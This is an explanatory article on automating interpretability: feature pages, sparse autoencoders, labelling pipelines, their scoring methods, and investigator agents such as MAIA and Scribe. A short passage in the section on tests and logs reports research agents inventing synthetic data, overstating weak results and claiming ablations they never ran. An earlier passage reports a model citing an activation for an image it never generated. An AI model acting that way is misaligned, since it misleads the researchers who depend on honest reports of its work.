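# Automated interpretability agents and the future of human feature browsing

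## Feature browsing and the tools that automate it

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain neural networks by breaking them into parts small enough to understand. In a language model, these parts are mostly neurons and features. Researchers have put millions of them online, each with its own web page showing the passages of text that activate it. Feature browsing means clicking through these pages and reading them without a fixed question. Language models now write the short descriptions at the top of the pages, and AI agents have begun to run the follow-up tests that a curious person would run. Researchers disagree about how much of this work people should still do by hand.

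### Neurons and their limits

A neuron is a unit in a network that multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. The output is called the neuron's activation. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives an example with the inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and the weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, which produce a sum of 0.666. The function in the example, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the activation is also 0.666. With the weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92, the same inputs give a negative sum, so the activation is zero. In a language model, the neurons that people browse are in the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, and each has a new activation at every token.

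The oldest way to find out what a neuron does is to look for the input that activates it most. Feucht and Bau trace the idea to Dumitru Erhan's 2009 work on a network that recognised handwritten digits. Early units in that network responded most strongly to lines and curves in particular positions, and later ones to whole digits. The method can give clean results. In a network that sorts photographs by scene, researchers found a unit that fires on snow, and switching off that one unit lowered the network's accuracy on ski resorts by 9 to 10%.

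Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls this polysemanticity and traces it to superposition, in which a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own weighted combination of neurons. This works because most concepts are absent from most text, so they seldom interfere with each other.

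Superposition is probably not the only reason neurons fire for unrelated patterns. Bricken and colleagues imagine a network with a single on/off neuron and four equally common patterns, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires for only one pattern, the average prediction loss (lower is better) is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires for two unrelated patterns, even without superposition.

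### Sparse autoencoders

To get at the concepts instead of the neurons, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on the activations of the first. Its hidden layer usually has many more units than the layer it reads, and each of those units is a feature: a direction in the space of activations that researchers treat as standing for one pattern or concept. Bricken and colleagues write the decomposition as

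$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here **x** is the list of activations at one token, **d**ᵢ is the direction that belongs to feature *i*, *f*ᵢ(**x**) is how strongly that feature is active, and **b** is a constant offset. Training pushes down both the squared gap between the original and rebuilt activations and the total strength of the active features. The penalty on total strength drives most of the *f*ᵢ to zero, which is what "sparse" refers to. Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether a model is fundamentally made of such features or whether they are just a convenient description after the fact.

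The number of features grew quickly. That 2023 work studied a layer of 512 neurons and focused on a set of 4,096 features, though its largest SAE had 131,072. Eight months later, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) reported SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model of the AI company Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any token. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE were dead, meaning they never fired in a sample of ten million tokens, which left about 12 million live ones.

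Even a modest set of SAEs produces a large number of features when it covers a whole model. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses one SAE of roughly 16,000 features after each of the 26 layers of a Gemma model, from Google's open family, for a total of 425,984 features. A person who spent one minute on each would need about 7,100 hours, or three and a half years of full-time work. At that rate, the live features in the largest Claude set would take a century. The supply of features also keeps growing. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) provides SAEs for every layer of every size of Gemma 3.

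### What a feature page contains

The best-known public browser is Neuronpedia, a free and open-source site created by Johnny Lin. Its search tool now covers more than 50 million features and similar objects. Visitors can search feature descriptions by meaning, or type in a sentence and see which features respond to it.

The label, also called an explanation, is at the top left of a feature's page. It can be as short as one word. On one page for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, Neuronpedia's label is "testing", written by a small Gemini model. A person has to read further to find out whether the feature concerns software tests, medical tests or school exams.

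The page mainly lists the passages in which the feature fired most strongly, with colour marking the strength at each token. Weaker examples are also worth reading, because the strongest ones can make a feature seem narrower than it is. Templeton and colleagues studied a feature whose strongest examples nearly all referred to the Golden Gate Bridge, while weaker ones included other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. They suggest that the activation might track how confident the model is or how central an example is to the concept, that the SAE might separate concepts imperfectly, or that their own description of the feature might be slightly off. They worry less about the faintest activations, since the strong ones have the most effect on what the model does.

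Two more columns, "positive logits" and "negative logits", list the tokens that the feature makes more likely or less likely to come next. For one Gemma feature, Neuronpedia lists "Dashboard", "dashboard", "dashboards" and "DASH" among the promoted tokens, with weights up to 2.17. The suppressed tokens, which include "wine" and "EconPapers", are unrelated to each other and have no weight beyond 0.36, so they probably mean little. The feature is active on 0.003% of tokens, or roughly 90 times in a sample of three million tokens, which is about the size of the sample the page draws on.

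Besides this fixed information, the page lets visitors test the feature themselves. *SAE Features*, Neuronpedia's guide, describes a box where they can type any text and immediately see where the feature fires. They can also vote on labels, write their own, leave comments and save features to shared lists. A separate tool lets them steer the model, which means turning a feature up or down while the model writes. When Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest normal value, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. Steering shows what a feature causes, which visitors can't learn from the passages alone because those show only what goes along with it.

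### One feature, step by step

Templeton and colleagues tested a feature in the smallest of the Claude SAEs by giving the model a short Python function with a variable misspelt as "rihgt". The feature fired almost continuously from that point on. To check whether it detected only misspelt names in Python, they tried similar bugs in C and Scheme, and it fired there too. They then tried misspelt English prose to see whether it responded to typing errors of any kind, and it did not fire.

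The remaining description, typos in code, was still too narrow. The feature also fired when a program divided by zero or passed an invalid input to a function, and the passages from the training data contained other kinds of mistakes. The researchers settled on the description "code error". They were cautious about how broadly it applied because they suspected that many other features represent particular kinds of errors.

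In the steering experiments that followed, holding the feature at a high value made the model invent an error message for correct code. Holding it at a strongly negative value on code with a bug made the model predict the output the program would have produced without the bug. With a small addition to the prompt, the model also rewrote the code correctly, though this effect depended on the exact wording.

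Someone who had stopped at the first example would have written a plausible but wrong label. Correcting it required choosing inputs that could disprove the current guess, not just reading a list of top examples. Researchers are now trying to automate this step with investigator agents, which are language models that choose their own experiments.

### Looking something up and looking around

People use feature pages in two different ways, one of which is to answer a question they already have. Templeton and colleagues tested how completely their features covered familiar categories, including the London boroughs. For each concept, they ran a prompt that named it, took the five most active features on the final token, had Claude label each one, and asked a human rater whether any label picked out the concept specifically. The standard was fairly strict. For Richard Feynman, a label about mid-20th-century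 physicists would fail, while one that added "especially Richard Feynman" would just pass. Claude could name every borough when asked, yet the largest SAE had features for only about 60% of them. This procedure already automated the searching and describing, leaving only the final judgement to a person.

People also browse features without a particular target. A reader can start at the Golden Gate Bridge feature and find Alcatraz and the Presidio among the features with the closest directions, then Lake Tahoe and Yosemite further out, and eventually tourist attractions as far away as the Isle of Skye. The same reader might compare SAEs of different sizes and notice that a single "San Francisco" feature in the smallest becomes two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Templeton and colleagues recommend this kind of browsing "to get a sense" of how closeness between directions relates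 to similarity between concepts.

People claim that browsing features gives them a feel for how models represent things, which might later suggest a good hypothesis or make a bad one look suspicious. That benefit is much harder to check than the answer to a set question, such as a count of boroughs. This also makes the case for automation uneven. An agent that answers set questions faster than a person has replaced a lookup, but it has not obviously replaced what the person was learning by browsing.

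### From volunteers to language models

Neuronpedia initially relied on people to help explain neurons. Lin (2025), in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, dates the site to the summer of 2023, when it was a reference work for the neurons of GPT-2 Small, an early and very small OpenAI model. GPT-4 had already written explanations for those neurons, but Lin wrote on the funding site Manifund that they "aren't great" and that this was why the site asked people for help. People contributed through a game with pixel art, leaderboards and an item shop, in which they studied a neuron's activations and proposed an explanation.

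Lin reports that the players submitted over 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. (Lin's progress update from around the start of 2024 gives a total of about 20,000, so the two figures may count different things.) This is a good result for the volunteers, but the scores came from a language model that used each explanation to predict a neuron's activations on the text known to activate it most strongly. A high score is therefore little evidence that an explanation fits the weaker examples.

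The game closed in early 2024, when the site shifted to serving SAE researchers. By March 2025, Lin counted more than 50 million explanations in its public data, more than players could have written. The machine-written labels vary in quality. One GPT-2 feature on Neuronpedia has similar labels from two different models, "mentions of blog posts" and "references to blog posts and related content". Elsewhere, Neuronpedia has published a language model's working notes in place of a label, including a list of tokens and a plan to look for what they have in common.

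The audience for the tools is changing as well. In August 2026, Lin released the software that runs the site's experiments, expecting people to use it through their AI agents (Lin, 2026, *Introducing: interp-engine*).

### Points of dispute

Views differ on whether human browsing is obsolete. One view is that people should hand the work to machines, because SAEs can have millions of features and nobody can interpret each one manually, as *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* points out. Another is that people should keep browsing, because a patient reader can already understand neurons and features, and learns things from the reading that a label cannot convey. A third is that reading features one by one is becoming obsolete, whether people or machines do it. Anthropic reports that studying transcripts through SAE features remains unwieldy and that many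 of the features are "boring", which gives this view some support.

The disagreement also depends on two narrower questions. The first is whether automated labelling merely repeats the mistakes human labellers would have made or multiplies them across millions of pages. The second is whether browsing gives researchers an intuition about models that they may lose if they stop, and could not easily regain.

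## How labelling pipelines and investigator agents work

The label "code error" took several rounds of guessing and testing. A labelling pipeline automates only the first round. A language model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a label, and another model scores the label. An investigator agent also automates the later rounds.

### The first pipeline

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) divided the work among three models, an approach most pipelines still follow. The subject model, GPT-2 XL, is the one being studied. The explainer, GPT-4, receives passages that strongly activate a neuron, along with the activation at each token, and writes a short explanation. The simulator, also GPT-4, receives the explanation without the activations and predicts how strongly the neuron will fire at each token of a text.

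The simulation score is the correlation between the predicted and the true activations:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (s_t-\bar{s})(a_t-\bar{a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t-\bar{s})^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar{a})^2}}$$

Here *a*ₜ is the true activation at token *t*, *s*ₜ is the simulator's prediction, and the bars mark averages. The score is 1 if the two rise and fall in exact proportion and about 0 if they have no linear relationship. It doesn't depend on scale, so a simulator that predicts every activation at half its true size still scores 1.

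Bills and colleagues also proposed a stricter test. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, explain how it works: the researchers replace the neuron's activations with the simulator's predictions while the subject model is running, and measure how much the model's next-token probabilities change. The ablation score is

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\left[D\big(m(x;\,n=s),\,m(x)\big)\right]}{\mathbb{E}_x\left[D\big(m(x;\,n=\mu),\,m(x)\big)\right]}$$

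where *m*(*x*) is the model's normal output on text *x*, *n* = *s* means that the predictions stand in for the neuron, *n* = *μ* means that the neuron is stuck at its average value, and *D* is a measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities (the Jensen–Shannon divergence). A score of 1 means the predictions are a perfect substitute. A score of 0 means they do no better than the constant. This test is expensive to run, so Bills and colleagues mostly relied on the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable proxy.

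Most of the explanations scored poorly. In its announcement of the same name, OpenAI reports that over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had explanations scoring at least 0.8, or roughly one in 300. Even a high-scoring explanation can fail to show what a neuron does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops, which might cause the model to capitalize the next word or might help it count sentences. The label "full stops" would predict the neuron's activations equally well in both cases.

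### Delphi, from corpus to label

Gonçalo Paulo and colleagues at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, built the open-source pipeline now called Delphi to interpret SAE features. They describe it in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*.

The first step is to run a large body of text through the model and record where and how strongly each feature fires. Paulo and colleagues used ten million tokens of web text in chunks of 256 tokens. The choice of text matters because a feature that never fires can't get a label. In an SAE with about 131,000 features per layer, trained on a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model, 15% of features on average never fired. When the researchers switched to a corpus closer to the SAE's own training data, this fell to 1%.

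Next, the pipeline selects 40 passages in which the feature is active and cuts each one to 32 tokens. That length is enough for most features, but not for one that depends on something several paragraphs earlier. Paulo and colleagues expect their pipeline to describe such features badly, and they leave the problem for future work.

The explainer, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, then receives the passages with the activating tokens marked and their strengths listed underneath. One worked example in its prompt contains the phrase "over the moon", with strengths of 5, 6 and 9 for the three words. The example includes two more idioms and ends with the desired label, which describes common idioms in text with a positive tone. The explainer's instructions are to be concise, ignore uninformative examples and not list several possible interpretations. These instructions keep the labels short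 but also discourage the explainer from reporting that two readings seemed plausible. Asking it to reason step by step before writing a label used more compute and did not noticeably improve the labels.

The researchers estimate that labelling costs $200 per million features. Scoring costs considerably more because the judge model must read many more passages than the explainer.

### Scoring a label

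Paulo and colleagues wanted an alternative to simulation partly because of its cost. They estimate that using the same Llama model to score 100,000 features on 100 passages each costs about $590 with their detection method and $3,600 with the cheaper of two versions of simulation. They also objected that simulation concentrates on passages where the feature fires, although these make up a tiny share of all text. EleutherAI adds that simulation rewards labels that are too broad. A simulator could mark the word "stop" everywhere it appears and still get a high correlation, even if the feature fires on "stop" only in certain contexts.

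Detection is a simpler task. The judge model reads the label and a mixed batch of passages, then predicts whether each one would activate the feature. If the label is about the "tight end" position in American football, the judge should accept a passage about the tight end Rob Gronkowski and reject one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*.

Suppose the test uses 50 passages that activate a feature and 50 that don't. The judge classifies 40 of the activating passages (hits) and 5 of the others (false alarms) as activating. It gets 40 + 45 = 85 of the 100 passages right, for a detection score of 85%.

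The score depends on where the activating passages came from. Suppose the 50 were drawn evenly from five bands of activation strength, and the judge recognised all 10 from the strongest band, then 9, 8, 7 and 6 from the successively weaker ones. At the same recognition rates, the same label would have scored 95% if all 50 had come from the strongest band, giving 50 hits, and 75% if all 50 had come from the weakest, giving 30. The even split between activating and other passages also makes a label look more precise than it is. If the feature fired in one passage out of a thousand, a false-alarm rate of 10% would produce about 125 false alarms for every hit.

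Sampling affects the label as well as its score. One Gemma feature fires on "buffer" and on similar-looking words such as "Buffy" and "buffs". When the explainer was given only the strongest examples, it labelled the feature as the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. That label had a detection score of 0.74 across the full range of activations. A label written from a random sample of the full range also covered the television character and the enthusiasts, and scored 0.93. The researchers would have had little reason to notice the omission if they had tested the first label only on the strongest examples.

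A wider sample can also produce a worse label. Another feature responds to descriptions of food, often leftovers. The explainer identified this pattern from the strongest examples, and its label scored 0.89. When given a random sample, it produced a vague description of words near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54, barely better than chance. On average, though, labels written from a broad sample did better than those written from the strongest examples.

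Fuzzing tests a label on tokens instead of passages. The judge sees a passage with certain words marked and decides whether those words are the ones that activate the feature. A label's fuzzing and detection scores can differ widely. One label, which described verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.9 on fuzzing because the feature does fire on words like "is". It scored 0.43 on detection because nearly every English sentence contains such a verb and the label didn't indicate which of those sentences activate the feature. Human ratings of a sample of labels correlated best with fuzzing scores (a rank correlation of 0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59).

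Two other scores rank passages instead of sorting them into yes and no. Surprisal scoring measures how much better a language model predicts a passage after reading the label than after reading a dummy label, "Various unrelated sentences". Embedding scoring uses a small model to measure how similar the passage and the label are in meaning. In both cases, the final score is the probability that a randomly chosen activating passage ranks above a randomly chosen non-activating one, so 0.5 is chance.

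None of these scores measures what a feature does to the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes Gemma produce words to do with reputation but has no simple description in terms of the text that activates it. Its detection score was 0.6. For features like this, which are output-centric, they proposed intervention scoring:

$$S = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\log p(z \mid \text{steered text}) - \log p(z \mid \text{normal text})\big]$$

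For each prompt *x*, the subject model writes one continuation with the feature turned up and one without. The judge reads each and estimates how probable the label *z* is. A good label is more probable given the steered text. Steering strength must be the same in every comparison, because a strong enough push can make a model repeat a single word, which is easy to label. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores, which suggests that some features look uninterpretable only because their labels describe what activates them rather than how they affect the output.

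### Training a better explainer

In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024), Choi, Huang and colleagues at the research lab Transluce labelled all 458,752 MLP neurons in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. They kept the simulation score and focused on generating better candidate labels. The explainer wrote many labels for each neuron, each based on a different selection of the strongest examples. A simulator then scored the labels by how well they predicted the neuron's activations on other passages, and the pipeline kept the best one.

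One neuron shows why this helps. Its strongest examples shared a few letters but no topic. They included a notice to shareholders, a software bug report, a Russian text about data sets and an Italian one about black holes. One of the explainer's guesses, technical information or official documentation, scored 0.01. Another, mentions of stability or reliability, scored 0.08. A third, a list of word fragments that included "ab", "stab" and "CAB", scored 0.86.

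The researchers then fine-tuned the explainer, GPT-4o-mini, on its own best explanations, chosen from 50 candidates per neuron for a sample of 2,000 neurons. The original explainer would have needed about 150 candidates to match what the fine-tuned one achieved with 50. They also fine-tuned a small Llama model as the simulator, because using a large one on every candidate would have been too slow. With 25 candidates per neuron, the whole database cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents a neuron.

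This method tests more candidate labels but collects no new evidence about the neuron. The simulator's test set consisted of the 20 passages that activated the neuron most strongly plus 5 random ones, so the winning labels mainly describe strong activations. Choi and colleagues also warn that a trained simulator could learn links between wording and activations that make no sense to people, in which case choosing the best of 25 labels would favour high-scoring labels that are hard to understand.

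### MAIA, the first agent with a laboratory

OpenAI's 2023 work already contained the beginnings of an agent. Scores improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples to its explanation and revised it based on how the neuron responded to them. The procedure was a fixed script with one kind of experiment.

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduces MAIA, an agent that designs its own experiments to study networks that process images. MAIA uses GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images, to write short Python programs that call a set of tools. One tool returns the 15 images from a large collection that activate a neuron most. Another generates new images from a description, and a third edits images. MAIA usually starts with the 15 real images and then makes its own. If a neuron seems to respond to bow ties, MAIA can generate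 images of a pet and a child wearing one to see whether the wearer matters, or replace the bow tie with a plain shirt to see whether the activation drops.

MAIA's instructions tell it to write down several hypotheses, some general and some specific, which Delphi's explainer is told not to do. MAIA must test all of them and give a final answer only after several experiments support it. If the neuron responds to more than one thing, the answer should list each of them.

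The researchers tested MAIA partly on 85 artificial neurons whose behaviour they had specified. Some responded to one concept, some to either of two, and some to a concept only when another was present, such as a dog when there is also a leash. Photographs of dogs on leashes can't show whether the leash matters, but a generated picture of a dog without one might. Human judges checked the descriptions against the known answers and preferred MAIA's in 73% of comparisons with MILAN, an earlier system that labels a fixed set of images in one pass. The test covered only concepts that an object detector can find in a picture, so it left out features such as edges or the wheel-and-spoke pattern shared by flowers and bicycle tyres.

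In a more practical test, the researchers trained a network to recognise dog breeds from pictures in which each breed nearly always appeared against the same kind of background. MAIA examined 50 of the network's neurons and selected the 22 that seemed to respond to the dog rather than the background. A classifier using only those 22 was 83.7% accurate on pictures with different backgrounds, compared with 73.1% for the original network.

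MAIA also showed what Rott Shaham and colleagues call confirmation bias. In one case, it generated an underwater image that activated a neuron more than any of the real examples had, then stopped testing and wrote a label specific to that image. The prompt may have contributed, since it told MAIA to update its hypotheses only when activations were higher than in earlier experiments. That rule gives one high activation more weight than many informative failures. MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* likewise reports that MAIA sometimes drew conclusions from minimal evidence.

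MAIA could ask a new instance of GPT-4V to describe the images without giving it the current hypotheses. This partly reduced the risk that the descriptions would be biased towards those hypotheses.

Other errors came from the tools. The image generator had trouble with requests such as a flagpole without a flag, and the editor sometimes failed to remove an object. If the editor leaves a bow tie in the picture, an unchanged activation looks like evidence that the bow tie doesn't matter. When the researchers replaced GPT-4V with a weaker model, Gemini 1.0 Pro, the model once reported an activation of 14.21 for a picture of a cat that it had never generated.

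Those models are now several generations old, but the design is still in use. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) replaces GPT-4V with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and lets the agent reuse data from earlier experiments. *AnyBottle* (2026) includes a version for small models that run locally, with a prompt that makes the agent conclude after 25 rounds.

### The loop for language model features

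Agents for language models follow much the same procedure, using sentences instead of pictures. For example, to investigate the Gemma feature that Neuronpedia labels "testing", an agent would start with that label and the strongest examples, and might write down three hypotheses: software tests, medical tests and school exams.

The agent would then need several kinds of test input. A positive input should activate the feature if a hypothesis is right, such as "The developer ran the test again." A negative control removes the supposed cause while changing as little else as possible, such as "The developer ran the program again." A contrastive input separates two hypotheses, so "The nurse ran the test again" should activate a medical feature but not a software one. The agent should also look for inputs that could falsify its preferred hypothesis. If that hypothesis is software tests, it could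 try a passage about debugging that never uses the word "test". If the feature did not activate, that would suggest it tracks the word rather than the activity.

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes an agent that works this way. For each hypothesis, the agent writes 12 positive inputs and 12 matched negatives, runs them through the model and calculates seven measures, including detection, fuzzing and surprisal. It ranks the hypotheses by their average position on these measures, looks at where the best ones are weakest, and writes revisions. It stops after a set number of rounds, for example five, or earlier if the leading hypothesis is stable and no new counterexamples appear. If two hypotheses with different meanings do about equally well, the agent reports both and flags the feature as polysemantic.

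One feature was originally labelled as expressions of knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting. The agent found that the passages were in informal French, which the label had missed. For another feature, the agent could not choose between code with equations and medical research, so it flagged the feature instead of picking one.

Across 300 features, with Gemini 2.5 Pro running the loop, a revised hypothesis ranked first 79% of the time. The figure was 64% with GPT-4o-mini and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet, which was tested on only 60 features. Each ranking included up to four revisions and one original label, so if all five were equally good, a revision would rank first 80% of the time. The French example shows that the loop can repair a bad label, but these percentages don't establish that it usually does.

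Random passages make weak negative controls because they are easy to reject, so they rarely expose a label that is too broad. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) therefore look for negative sentences that closely resemble the activating ones. *SAGE* (2025) and *Multi-shot AutoInterp* describe agents with similar cycles of hypothesis and experiment.

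Steering is often optional. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent can steer a feature, but by default the result does not affect the ranking, so its labels still mostly describe what activates a feature. *From Input to Output* (2026) presents DAFI, an agent that keeps three hypotheses about each feature: what activates it, what it promotes, and how the two are connected. DAFI steers the feature in contexts that naturally activate it and can revise any of the three hypotheses based on the results. It can also insert every token in the model's vocabulary into a short template to see which ones activate the feature, including tokens that are rare or absent in a stored corpus. When a revision works, DAFI saves the approach as a "skill" to reuse on later features.

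### What a person does at the same steps

Someone reading a feature page goes through a looser version of the same process.

| Step | Labelling pipeline | Investigator agent | Person browsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | A fixed sample of short passages | Top examples, then whatever its experiments return | The whole page, and any other page that looks related |
| Hypotheses | One, or the best-scoring of many | Several, written down | Often one, held in mind |
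| Tests | None before the label is final | Inputs it writes itself, sometimes steering | Typed sentences, steering, or nothing |
| Revision | None | After each round | Whenever something looks odd |
| Stopping | After one pass | At a set limit, or when the answer is stable | When satisfied or bored |
| Record | A label and a score | A log of experiments | Usually nothing |

Automated pipelines can test a label on more passages than most people would read for one feature. Delphi's standard test uses 100 passages that activate the feature, ten from each tenth of the strength range, and 100 that don't. An agent's log also lets someone else check why it rejected a hypothesis, whereas a person who spends an hour browsing a feature may leave no record of their reasoning.

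A person browsing features can see more of the context around each one than these systems do. Delphi's explainer reads passages but not the list of promoted tokens, which might quickly reveal an output-centric feature. It also isn't given any information about nearby features, so it can't detect when a label would fit ten of them equally well. An agent can run more kinds of test, but only those its tools allow, and only on hypotheses it comes up with. DAFI's saved skills carry investigation techniques from one feature to the next, but not knowledge of what the model contains.

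Two of these projects recorded how people worked. Rott Shaham and colleagues gave eight interpretability researchers the same tools and instructions as MAIA. The eight used a median of 7 interactions per neuron and as many as 39 on the hard ones. The annotator in Choi and colleagues' study spent about 3.6 minutes on each neuron and wrote three descriptions on average, checking each against the simulator's score. Both studies chose the neurons and asked for labels, so the people did the same task as the automated systems. Someone browsing also chooses which features to look at, as some agents now do by searching for features themselves, and can abandon the label to follow up a strange example. Delphi's explainer has instructions to skip uninformative examples, and MAIA's final answer has room only for a description and a label.

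## The case for handing browsing to agents

People who want agents to take over feature browsing usually start by pointing out that SAEs now have millions of features, most of which will go unread unless machines read them. An agent can also test its guesses while it reads, and it keeps a log of every step.

### What one layer would cost

Parkhamchuk and Payne built an agent to describe features in a Gemma SAE and report that each feature cost $0.39 to $1.70. At those rates, describing every feature in an SAE layer of 16,384 features would cost about $6,400 to $27,900. A person who spent ten minutes on each feature would need about 2,700 hours, which is well over a year of full-time work.

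| Features | Agent, at $0.39 to $1.70 each | Person, at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| One layer of a Gemma model (16,384) | $6,400 to $27,900 | 2,700 hours |
| All 26 layers of that model (425,984) | $166,000 to $724,000 | 71,000 hours |
| Live features in the largest Claude SAE (about 12 million) | $4.7 million to $20.4 million | 2 million hours |

The last row assumes that the price per feature would be the same in a much larger model, so it is only a rough guide.

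If a person takes ten minutes per feature, the agent costs between $2.30 and $10.20 for each hour of human work it replaces. Ten minutes is an assumption, and the annotator in Transluce's study was faster, averaging 3.6 minutes per neuron. At that speed one layer would take about 980 hours, and the agent would cost $6.50 to $28 for each hour saved. A fast reader might therefore cost little more than an expensive agent. The stronger argument for agents is that they save time, since a laboratory can run a thousand at once but can't easily hire a thousand people who know how to read a feature page.

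One-pass labels are far cheaper than either. Delphi's developers estimate that labelling the same layer would cost about $3, and scoring the labels by detection about $97 more. An agent costs roughly 60 to 280 times as much as the two together, so it makes most sense for features whose one-pass labels have failed. Running it on only the worst-scoring tenth of the layer would cost about $640 to $2,800.

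### Tests and logs

Goodfire, a startup that sells interpretability, argues in *You and Your Research Agent* that modern networks are "too vast for us to understand without powerful tools". Its agent, Scribe, writes and runs code in a notebook, a file that keeps code, results and commentary together. In an early trial, staff gave Scribe the genomics model Evo 2, an SAE trained on it, and the genome of the bacterium *E. coli*, and asked it to find interesting features related to known biology. One of the features it picked out fires on DNA that codes for ribosomal RNA. Researchers from Goodfire and the Arc Institute had already reported that feature in their Evo 2 paper.

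Scribe's task was close to browsing because nobody had told it which feature to look for. But the result is a single success that the company chose to publish, and people had already found the feature.

Goodfire also argues that agents notice things a specialist would miss. A machine-learning researcher might see nothing special in Evo 2 behaving differently after the sequences TAA, TAG and TGA. An agent that knows biology would recognise them as the three stop codons, which mark the end of a protein's instructions. Agents should have the same advantage with any feature about a subject or language that the person reading the page doesn't know.

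Automation also makes it practical to run the same experiment on every unit in a model. The *Neuron Persona Library* records how Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, answered "Who are you?" when each of its 442,368 MLP neurons was pushed up and then down. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. With one neuron pushed up, it said it was a smallpox virus. Another language model, Claude Haiku 5.5, sorted and described the replies, which would have taken a person nearly 2,500 hours at ten seconds each.

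This was a fixed script, not an agent that chose its own tests, but it turned up leads that no one would have found by opening pages at random. Some of these leads are fragile, since under strong pushes about a third of the replies changed when the makers altered only how they batched the prompts. When they reran 580 of the clearest personas in three batch layouts, 536 held up. No human has checked the labels.

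Logs are supposed to make such checking possible. Scribe gives each notebook a timestamp and a descriptive name, so a researcher can return to an experiment months later and see the code behind a claim. Parkhamchuk and Payne gave their agent simple tools, partly because the transcripts are easy to read. But someone has to read them, and Goodfire calls human verification the main bottleneck. If a person spent ten minutes checking each feature in a random 5% of the layer, the check would take about 140 hours.

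That time would probably be well spent, because Goodfire found its agents biased towards optimism. Some made up synthetic data when a bug blocked the real experiment. Others described a mediocre score as a meaningful signal or accepted a suspicious 100% accuracy as a breakthrough. In the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan describes agents that claimed to have run ablation studies when their code showed they hadn't. A reader can catch such claims by checking a saved notebook.

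Goodfire's partial remedy is to have a second agent criticise the first one's work, either afterwards or while the experiment is running. Tan goes further and argues that automation won't advance interpretability unless evaluation is also automated to some extent. Tan's system checks whether an agent followed its plan, whether its experiments can be rerun, and whether its findings extend to new cases. But researchers don't yet have good tools for evaluating the evaluators, so people still do some of the checking.

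### Goodfire's study of neurons

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most ambitious recent evidence that agents can do this work. The team studied a model's own neurons instead of SAE features. Their paper accompanies *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay in which Cammarata argues that neurons are much easier to understand than most researchers believe.

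All five researchers work at Goodfire, which has a large financial stake in the answer. It raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*. In November 2026, The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had held talks with the company about an acquisition or partnership. Goodfire has published an atlas of the neurons, so outsiders can check for mistakes, and some have begun testing the claims.

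The model was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has a mixture-of-experts design. Most of its MLP neurons are in groups called experts. At each token, a small component called the router chooses a few experts to run, and one shared expert always runs.

Tigges and colleagues first tested how many of the neurons in the chosen experts matter. At each token, they kept the strongest 7.8% of activations (320 out of 4,096 in each layer) and set the others to zero. The model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. Descriptions usually fit strong activations better than weak ones, so if the weak ones hardly affect the model, an agent labelling neurons can concentrate on the strong ones.

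#### How far the sparsity result extends

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested whether this holds beyond one model by measuring 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The study fixed the permitted rise in loss at the same 2.9% and counted how many neurons each model had to keep per token. In ordinary "dense" models, where every neuron runs on every token, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the other three dense families, by a factor of 1.4 to 6.1.

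The study also casts doubt on the headline figure of 7.8% for Goodfire's own model. Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert untouched and didn't count its neurons. With those included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12% to stay within the same loss, so most neurons were still dispensable at any given token.

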